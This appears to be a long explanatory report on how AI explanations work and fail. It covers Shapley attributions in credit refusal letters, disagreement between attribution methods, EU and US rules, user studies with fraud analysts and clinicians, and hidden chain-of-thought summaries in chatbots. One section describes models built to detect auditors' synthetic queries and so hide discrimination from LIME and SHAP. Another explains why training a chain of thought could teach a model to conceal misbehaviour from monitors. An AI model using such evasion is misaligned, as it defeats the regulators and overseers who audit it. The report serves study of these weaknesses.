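In this formula, φᵢ is the share of the difference that goes to input i, and n is the number of inputs. S runs through every set of inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In the lender's version, v(S) is the score of an imaginary person who has the refused applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The result is the same as changing the inputs one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's, in every possible order, and averaging each input's effect over all the orders.

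Two inputs can be changed in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half. Suppose reference applicant A earns $60,000, owes $8,000 and scores 60. If A had this applicant's income, A would score 50. If A also had her debt, A would score 30, the same as she does. In this order, income accounts for −10 and debt for −20. In the other order, her debt lowers A's score from 60 to 55, and her income then lowers it to 30, so debt accounts for −5 and income for −25. The averages are −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debt. They add up to the full gap of −30, and income is the main reason.

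Now take reference applicant B, who earns $42,000, owes only $1,000 and also scores 60.

| Invented scores | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 60 | 60 |
| With this applicant's income only | 50 | 58 |
| With this applicant's debt only | 55 | 45 |
| With both (this applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| Income's share of the gap | −17.5 | −8.5 |
| Debt's share of the gap | −12.5 | −21.5 |

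The main reason is now debt, even though the model, the applicant, her score and the score it is compared with have not changed.

Both results describe the model accurately. With A's income and her own debt, she would score 55 and get the loan, but with A's debt and her own income, she would score only 50. B's debt with her own income would take her to 58, and B's income with her own debt only to 45. The main reason for her refusal is therefore her income when she is compared with A, and her debt when she is compared with B. A letter that gives a main reason without mentioning the comparison leaves out information she needs to interpret that reason.

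The mathematics doesn't determine which reference applicant to use. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) reproduces a theorem that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three desirable properties, one of which is that the shares add up to the full gap. But the theorem takes the scores v(S) as given, and they depend on the reference. That the shares add up is therefore no evidence that the lender made a sensible comparison. A lender could try several references and keep the one that produces the reason it prefers to give.

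Regulation B gives lenders considerable freedom in how they choose the reasons to report. For credit scoring systems, the CFPB's official interpretation describes two acceptable methods and accepts others that produce substantially similar results. One method compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other compares the applicant with all applicants.

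### How often the main reason changes

The two-input example shows only that a change is possible. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often it happens in simulated credit records, where they knew every applicant's true risk. They trained a model made of many decision trees. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 applicants who had only just passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random, and in the other they chose those the model's trees sorted most similarly to the refused applicant.

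In this simulation, using a different comparison group changed the main reason in the letter for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which removed the model's errors, changed it for only 7%.

One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit card limit. The randomly chosen group used as much of their limits, but nearly half of them had no late payments. Compared with them, she fell short mainly because of late payments, and her card borrowing counted slightly in her favour. The similar applicants had all paid late too, but used only 27% of their limits. In that comparison, her card borrowing was the main reason and her late payments came second. A letter based on the first comparison would therefore not have mentioned card borrowing. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in reasons was unusually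 large, but even in a milder case the applicant would work on a different problem depending on which letter she got.

The first comparison also counted the length of her credit history against her, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. This was faithful to the model, though a reader would take it for an error. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that, among people who borrow heavily on their cards, those with a short history are a lower risk. The length of her history was a true reason for her score, since it accounted for a noticeable part of the gap in scores, but given the rest of her record it was almost no help in predicting whether she would default.

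Even with a correct attribution, the lender may not know which reason to print. The software treated the card balance, the limit and the percentage used as one group, because changing one without the others would produce an impossible record. But "revolving credit" is too broad a reason to help much. Someone still has to decide whether the letter should cite a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and the group's share of the attribution doesn't show which.

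Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law's purposes narrow the choice of reference. The letter explains why the lender refused someone it could have approved, and should show her where she fell short, so she should be compared with a person close to the pass mark. They apply this argument to a procedure developed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank that later filed a patent application for it. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a very favourable one, a profile at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues make a good case against that choice, because an applicant can qualify with a weaker profile. But Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups were both close to the pass mark and still produced different reasons for a third of applicants, so requiring a reference close to the pass mark rules out some bad comparisons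 but doesn't identify a single correct one.

### Methods that disagree

Changing the method can also change the reason. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), doesn't need a reference applicant. It generates many variations on the refused applicant, such as one with slightly more income or slightly less debt, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, giving the most influence to the variations that resemble her most, and presents the weights as the explanation. The sum is meant to approximate the model only for applicants similar to her. The weights depend on how similar a variation must be to have much influence, and partly on chance, because LIME generates the variations randomly.

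Krishna, Han and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four other attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and even about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the results, and many used whichever method they preferred.

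Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of an explanation's faithfulness disagree too, so testing each explanation doesn't resolve the problem. They imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 points to her risk score, where higher is worse, though neither would add anything alone. Her late payments add 3 points and her recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever the rest of her record looks like. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and recent applications.

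But correcting her card use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had misreported her card use, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a lender applies a penalty to anyone with either of two faults, an applicant with both can correct one and still get the penalty, so this ranking would count neither fault as a reason.

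The same numbers show how two erasure tests can favour different letters. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the risk score falls when the factors named in the letter change to the reference applicant's values. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the added risk remains when only those factors keep the refused applicant's values. A faithful explanation should do well on both tests.

| Reasons in the letter | Points removed by changing them | Points they add on their own |
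|---|---|---|
| Late payments, recent applications | 5.5 of 9.5 | 5.5 of 9.5 |
| Late payments, card use | 7 of 9.5 | 3 of 9.5 |

The second letter scores higher on comprehensiveness and the first on sufficiency. Card use has no effect without the short credit history, so it scores badly when tested alone, but removing it eliminates the whole joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the test that fits the explanation's purpose rather than look for one correct test. Comprehensiveness better suits a letter meant to help people find errors and improve their credit, though that argument is based on the purposes of the law, not on the mathematics.

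In a 2022 footnote, the CFPB told lenders to check that their post-hoc explanations were accurate, but it did not name a test, so a lender could have picked one that its explanations passed.

### Models built to fool the explanation

Both LIME and SHAP query the model about people who don't exist. In the two-input example, nobody applied with A's debt and this applicant's income, yet the score of 50 for that combination helped determine the main reason. The model may behave differently with such combinations than with real applicants, and its designers can build it to do so.

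In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that first predicted whether a record was real or made up. The classifiers then used a protected characteristic, such as race or gender, to decide on real records and a harmless factor to decide on made-up ones. On a data set of German credit applications, the classifier discriminated by gender. Because LIME and SHAP test a model mostly on made-up records, their explanations often presented the harmless factor as the most important one. LIME was generally easier to fool than SHAP.

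A lender has to carry out this attack deliberately, so it doesn't show that an honest lender's explanations are false. It matters mainly to regulators and auditors. If the notices are meant to deter discrimination, the lenders most likely to manipulate them are those that want to discriminate. An inspector who runs SHAP on such a lender's model may get the answer the lender planned.

The newer simulation offers some reassurance about honest models. Sudjianto and Burakov tested their model on invented applicants, each combining figures from a refused applicant and a reference applicant. Its errors on these were about as large as its errors on the refused applicants themselves. But the simulation used only six groups of inputs and kept closely linked figures together. A model with hundreds of inputs gives the software many more chances to create an implausible applicant.

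### Models that explain themselves

The usual proposal is for lenders to use models simple enough to read. In a traditional scorecard, each answer earns a fixed number of points, and the total determines whether the applicant gets credit. The lender can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the points, so it doesn't need a tool like LIME, which approximates the model and can get it wrong.

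There is fairly good evidence that lenders can use interpretable models without losing much accuracy. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on about 10,000 home-equity credit lines and challenged researchers to explain a model that predicted repayment. Chen, Lin and colleagues instead built an interpretable model, which was as accurate as neural networks on the same data (*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, 2018). In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Radin put the gap between the best interpretable and the best opaque models at less than one percentage point.

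That is a single data set, with a couple of dozen inputs that experts had already prepared. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets and found that several complex methods predicted better than logistic regression, the standard basis for scorecards. Even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money to a lender with millions of customers, and can also lead it to lend to some people it would have refused using a simpler model.

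Scorecards also miss effects that depend on the rest of the record. A scorecard deducts the same number of points for using 85% of a credit limit whether the file is fifteen years old with no late payments or two years old with recent ones. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated data in which the length of a credit history had this kind of effect. Where the length mattered appreciably, the values that a traditional scorecard would use gave the right direction for its effect only 28% of the time. Because the data were designed to contain the effect, this result shows that a scorecard can miss it, but not how often scorecards do so in practice.

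Even with a readable model, the lender has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose a scorecard gives her 12 points for income and 18 for debt. People just above the pass mark average 20 and 24, while all applicants average 16 and 27. She is further behind the first group on income (8 points, against 6 for debt), but further behind the average for all applicants on debt (9 points, against 4 for income). The official interpretation of Regulation B accepts both methods, so the lender could lawfully put either reason first. But anyone who has the scorecard can see exactly where the difference comes from.

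### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing too low. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

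The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

On this reading, the GDPR requires a lender's explanation to be both true and understandable. It must describe the process "actually applied", so a convincing account of a different process isn't enough. It must also be intelligible, so the lender can't just hand over a printout of the model. The wording of Regulation B is stricter about accuracy, but it lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining further.

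The Court's suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual test that the company runs for the customer. The invented lender could write: "With an income of $60,000 and the same debt, you would have scored 55 and we would have approved the loan." This statement is true of the model, makes the comparison explicit, and can be followed by an ordinary reader. But the lender still chooses which change to mention, and could pick one the applicant can't make when a modest reduction in her debt would also have worked.

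A company can't avoid this duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The right to this information applies mainly to decisions made without human involvement. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had already ruled that calculating a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

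Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, if the Act classes the system as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article requires the explanation to be understandable, but only implies that it must be true, since an element that played no part in the decision can't have been a main one. Regulation B, by contrast, explicitly requires accuracy. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already give people the same right, so people refused credit by a fully automated decision will still mainly rely on the GDPR.

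Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a refused borrower would be unwise to count on it before December 2, 2027. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for uses such as credit scoring now apply from the later date. A lawyer might argue that Article 86 applies already, because it is outside the chapter that contains most of those duties. But it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, which is in that chapter.

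## Fraud analysts and doctors shown explanations of a model's advice

An explanation of a model's output may go to the person it affects, as in a refusal letter, or to a professional who acts on it. A fraud analyst may see a risk score for an order along with the factors that raised it, and a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis next to an X-ray with one area highlighted. In both cases, the explanation is meant to help the professional judge how much to trust the advice.

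A 2018 study compared how well five anaesthetists spotted patients at risk of low blood oxygen with and without a model's advice and SHAP explanations. It didn't test the advice without the explanations, so any improvement may have come from the advice alone. The study therefore provides no evidence about the explanations themselves, according to Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. A useful experiment has to compare advice that comes with an explanation to the same advice without one.

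### Fraud analysts at an online shop

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran such an experiment with Feedzai, a Portuguese fraud-detection company, using orders that customers placed with a large online merchant. The merchant's model scores each order from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The system approves orders below 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the orders in between, where the model is least certain. They can approve an order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

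Three professional analysts, the only ones available, reviewed past orders whose outcome the researchers knew. They saw 500 orders in each of seven conditions. They began with the order details alone, then also got the model's score, and finally also got a list of six factors, coloured red if they had raised the score and green if they had lowered it. In three conditions the factors came from real attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. In another the software picked the factors at random, and in the last it listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

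The researchers measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes would have cost the merchant:

Share of revenue lost = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of genuine orders declined) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

A genuine order counts as four times its value because the customer is likely to spend another three times that amount in later years. Declining it costs 0.8 of its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. A missed fraud costs three times its value, since the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. If analysts review ten $100 orders, eight of them genuine, and make one mistake of each kind, they lose $380 of a possible $3,200, or about 12%. Escalated orders count as correct but add ten minutes to the decision time.

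| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random factors | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
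| Score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

With the model's score, analysts decided 28 seconds faster on average, mostly because they escalated fewer orders. They also turned away fewer genuine customers. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of whether they decided correctly, and explanations from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed them down.

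Accuracy is a poor measure here. Analysts who saw LIME's explanations were the most accurate but also lost the most revenue, because they approved more orders, both legitimate and fraudulent. Only about 15% of the orders were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition, and caught no fraud. LIME also made the analysts most confident. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw the score alone.

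The random and irrelevant lists bear most directly on faithfulness. Analysts who saw them decided about as well as those who saw real explanations, so in this experiment it made no detectable difference to decisions whether the explanation had anything to do with the model. Analysts rated the quality of the information lower with these lists than with the order details alone, even though those details and the score were still on the screen. They had noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't escalate more orders.

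Each condition of the experiment contained roughly 75 frauds, and the analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone but 29 with LIME. That difference was not statistically significant, but a real effect of that size could easily go undetected in such a small sample. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations by the time the random lists appeared. The experiment is good evidence that these explanations brought no large benefit, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or some harm.

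*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same analysts, in which half of the orders were fraudulent. The analysts were right about 62% of the time with the order details alone, 51% when they also saw the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when explanations were added. Explanations appeared to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Analysts who are used to approving most orders would also miss many frauds in such a sample, whatever information they were shown. With a realistic share of fraud, the score raised accuracy, so there was no loss for explanations to recover.

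### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

The fraud model was a reasonable one that the merchant already used. Explanations might matter more when a model is seriously faulty, and regulators have hoped so. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to make its logic explainable so that clinicians can review it. Their University of Michigan report describes an experiment that tested the regulators' hope.

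Jabbour and colleagues published the experiment in JAMA in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and gave them descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). They assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's ratings. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with those ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

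Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. For the age-biased model, they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

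| Change in accuracy from a baseline of about 73% | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by eleven points. The heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that the patients didn't have.

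The heatmaps correctly pointed to the models' irrelevant shortcuts, which the researchers had deliberately made obvious, so unfaithful explanations can't account for this result. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the ratings. She told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not why. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to know that a model can learn to associate brittle bones with pneumonia, and then conclude that the model's rating is worthless for this patient.

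Clinicians did slightly better with the heatmaps for both kinds of model, so the study doesn't show that heatmaps did harm, but it does show that regulators can't count on them as a safeguard. The clinicians were younger than average and were answering an online survey, with no patient in front of them. On a ward, they might be more careful or have less time to look at the heatmap.

### Clinical studies since then

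More recent research on medical images has not overturned this result. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, clinicians did better with explanations that showed similar past cases or used medical concepts. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

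In one of the studies they cover, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's advice, and 88.5% with both advice and explanations. Most of the gain came from the advice, as it did for the fraud analysts. Of the changes the surgeons made to their answers because of the explanations, 31% were for the worse.

Some studies have found that explanations help. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes one that deliberately gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

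One hospital has put an explained model into use after adjusting the explanations to suit doctors. Since December 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai have been able to see a recommended insulin dose for patients with type 2 diabetes, along with the ten factors that supposedly mattered most. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, describe how they produced these factors. Their software looks for the set of contributions that keeps the following total as small as possible:

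Mismatch with the model's outputs + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

λ sets how heavily a conflict counts. A panel of three doctors reviewed the explanations and helped write the medical constraints, and the team repeated this process until the panel was satisfied.

Junior doctors chose doses more accurately with the system's help, senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed, and both groups became more confident. The system both recommends a dose and explains it, so the junior doctors' improvement may not have come from the explanations.

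The method also makes explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful. With λ at zero, the software would look only for the contributions that best match the model. The larger λ is, the more the explanation reflects what doctors think should matter. One constraint, for example, concerns missing records. These may well influence a model, because doctors order tests for a reason, but an explanation that leaves them out looks more sensible. If Jabbour's team had adjusted their heatmaps this way, the highlighting might have moved from the bones to the lungs while the model stayed just as biased. He and colleagues had specialists rate whether the explanations were "correct", but the specialists judged them against medical knowledge, not the model's behaviour.

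### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Laboratory experiments suggest why some explanations help and others don't. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, helped by an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues also found that, overall, people did better with explained advice than on their own, but no better than with unexplained advice.

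In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain from it, rather than simply being too inclined to trust machines. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. For example, a route drawn through a difficult maze lets someone see whether it runs into a wall without solving the maze.

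A simplified version of this account says that a person checks the advice if

p × L > c

where p is how likely she thinks the advice is to be wrong, L is what a mistake would cost her and c is the cost of checking. Suppose she thinks the advice is wrong one time in ten and a mistake would cost her $5. Checking is then worth up to 50 cents of effort. If working out the answer herself would take a dollar's worth of effort, she accepts the advice without checking. An explanation that cuts the cost to 20 cents makes checking worthwhile, and she catches more mistakes.

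An explanation can also lead her to check even less. If it leaves the cost of checking at a dollar but makes the AI seem competent, she may lower her estimate of p. This would account for Bansal's results. Highlighting a few words in a short review barely reduces the work of judging it, since she has to read the review anyway, but it gives the impression that the AI had good reasons. An explanation would then reduce overreliance if it did more to make checking easier than to lower her suspicion.

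The fraud analysts' experience fits this account. The six factors mostly restated information from the order, so they gave the analysts more to read without making the order easier to verify. In later interviews, one analyst reported double-checking the explanations, while another reported dropping them when they stopped making sense and then working much faster. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and for a record of how accurate such explanations had been.

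Highlighting can help people make better decisions even if it doesn't explain the model. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment based on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Participants chose which of several candidate documents best matched a summary. Most of those who saw highlighting from standard explanation methods believed it was helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one case, SHAP, one of these methods, failed to highlight a passage about rising river levels that distinguished the right document from the others. The researchers then tried highlighting the most similar sentences in the summary and the candidate document, regardless of what had influenced the model's score. People who saw this highlighting made better decisions than either of the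 other groups. The participants were not conference organisers, so the result still needs testing on the actual job.

The heatmaps in the hospital study fit this account less well. Clinicians still followed the biased model, even though it should have been easy to see that the highlighting was outside the lungs. This may be partly because the check is easy only for someone who knows what such highlighting implies. Clinicians who rejected the model's rating also still had to make the whole diagnosis themselves, and a mistake in an online survey harmed no one. These reasons are consistent with the account, but almost any result would be if the effort and benefits can be estimated afterwards. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers varied the effort themselves.

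In these cases, people check the answer rather than the explanation. A route that reaches the exit is correct even if the software found it differently from how the explanation describes. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help in this way, but only when people can verify the output. A doctor can't check a prediction of a patient's health in five years by looking at the X-ray again, so an explanation would have to help her judge the model instead, which requires it to be faithful.

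### Can people recognise a faithful explanation?

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked how far people's trust depends on whether an explanation is faithful. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors images that an AI had supposedly classified. The images were chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and butterflies of two species or two sexes. Each image came with a highlighted area and a faithfulness score, and participants rated the model from +2 (recommend) to −2 (reject). The researchers drew the highlighting by hand and made up the scores so they could pair sensible or silly highlighting with very high or very low scores.

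Experts, including people the researchers had just taught to tell the butterflies apart, trusted models whose highlighting matched their own knowledge. With the X-rays, sensible highlighting raised the doctors' ratings by 1.8 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.1 points when it was low. One doctor's test was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". But when the score is very low, the highlighting shows little about what influenced the model, so sensible highlighting is no reason to trust the model.

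Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is weak. Only one of their four comparisons between high and low faithfulness scores among laypeople, the one with butterflies, was statistically significant. With the X-rays, a high score raised the students' ratings by 0.3 and 0.1 points. More importantly, nobody had to detect faithfulness, because the score was printed next to the image. The study shows that laypeople may use such a score when they have no other basis for judging an explanation. The result for experts is stronger, since it was significant in every comparison. It is also worrying, because it suggests that doctors may approve of an explanation for being plausible even when they have been told that it is unfaithful.

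For a master's thesis from Lappeenranta in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight participants to rate 100 classifications of possible hate speech, including how faithful the explanations were. Each classification appeared in four versions, one with only the classifier's label and three with explanations written by a GPT language model. One of those three drew on SHAP scores. The correlation between the participants' ratings of faithfulness and the measured faithfulness was below 0.03, practically zero.

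That doesn't prove people can't recognise a faithful explanation, because Aziz counted an explanation as faithful if it matched the words marked as the rationale in a hate speech dataset. Those words are good reasons for the label, but the classifier may have reacted to different ones. An explanation that correctly reported a bad reason would have scored as unfaithful. The thesis also had only eight raters, although they gave 9,600 ratings between them.

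Its finding on calibration doesn't depend on that measure. Participants' trust was 96–98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. They also rated the versions with written explanations higher than the label alone.

Neither study shows whether people can tell if an explanation is faithful. The fraud analysts gave the random and irrelevant lists low ratings, but those lists were implausible as well as unfaithful, so either flaw could explain the ratings. A direct test would show people pairs of equally plausible explanations, only one of which matches how the model responds when its inputs change, and ask them to pick that one.

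## The reasoning that chatbots display, and what is left out

When someone asks a chatbot a difficult question, it may show a label such as "Thinking" and, under it, several paragraphs that seem to record how the model reached its answer. These products run on *reasoning models*, which companies have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold that text and show a reasoning summary that other software writes from it.

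### From the chain of thought to the screen

The summary reaches the user in four steps:

1. The model writes its chain of thought. This can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers who build products on the company's models.
2. A summariser condenses it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a similar guide to the company's Claude models, the summariser is a different model from the one the developer chose. It works fast enough for the summary to appear bit by bit.
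3. Filters may hold something back. In 2025 Anthropic returned some of Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* suggested that developers give their users a simple explanation. The summaries can cause trouble too. In the system card for its o1 model, a safety report, OpenAI (2024) noted that the summaries in ChatGPT were another place where content might break its policies.
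4. The app displays the summary or leaves it out. A company that builds its own product on one of these models makes that choice for its users.

This explanation can be inaccurate in two ways. The chain of thought may not match the computation that produced the answer, and OpenAI described whether it does as "an open research question". The summary may also not match the chain of thought. That should be much easier to check, because anyone who has both texts can compare them, but normally only the company has both.

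The summary does not influence the answer it accompanies because, according to Anthropic, the model doing the reasoning never receives it. The summary is a post-hoc explanation of the chain of thought, although the user usually reads it before the answer.

The developer guides contain sample summaries, some more helpful than others. OpenAI gives one for the question "What is the capital of France?", which the model answers with "The capital of France is Paris." The summary, written in the first person, describes the question as straightforward, mentions that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm" that Paris is known for, and ends with a plan to be brief. A reader could easily think the model itself had written the summary, and would learn nothing from it that helps her check the answer.

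In Anthropic's sample, the problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The summary lists three steps: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. A reader can confirm every step with a calculator, so the summary is useful even if the model got to 21 in some other way.

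### How display policies changed

OpenAI withheld o1's chain of thought from the day it announced the model, September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave the reasons as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs that, for example, a model was manipulating its user. If the company trained the model to keep this text polite and within policy, the model might learn to write acceptable text while behaving just as before, and monitoring would find nothing. So OpenAI decided not to train the chain of thought for policy compliance or to suit users' preferences. Because the untrained text might contain things the company didn't want its customers to read, it gave them a "model-generated summary" instead. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and said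 it was trying to partly make up for them by teaching the model to include any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer.

Software developer Simon Willison objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024). He complained that he would have to pay for text he couldn't see, and called the policy "a big step backwards" for people who need to know how a model handled their prompt. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning.

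The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone read the full reasoning of its R1 model, so outside researchers can test it, as they did in *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 reasoning models.

Anthropic used to show users its models' full reasoning but now withholds it. When it introduced visible thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed the full text. It switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, although Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still invited developers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. Anthropic's current guide rules this out for ordinary users of the service: "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought."

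According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now withhold the raw text of their models' reasoning, as OpenAI has done since 2024.

OpenAI makes an exception for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that offer these models to give developers the raw text unless the developers opt out. OpenAI will not do this for its own hosted models "for the time being".

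### What the products show now

The companies' current guides describe what a developer can get from each model, and so what an app can show its users. OpenAI's guide was written for GPT-5.5.

| Models | Most that a developer can see | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | Summary | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and other recent Claude models | Summary | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary | Summary |
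| Google's Gemini models | Summary | Nothing |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Raw chain of thought | Raw chain of thought |

Hiding even the summary lets the answer start to appear sooner, according to Anthropic, because its servers don't have to send the summary first. Since August 2026 Anthropic has also been testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates between a model's actions. In one sample update, the model has found a fault in a login program and is editing a file to fix it. Such a message helps a user follow the work and is easy to compare with the edited file, but it isn't presented as the whole reasoning.

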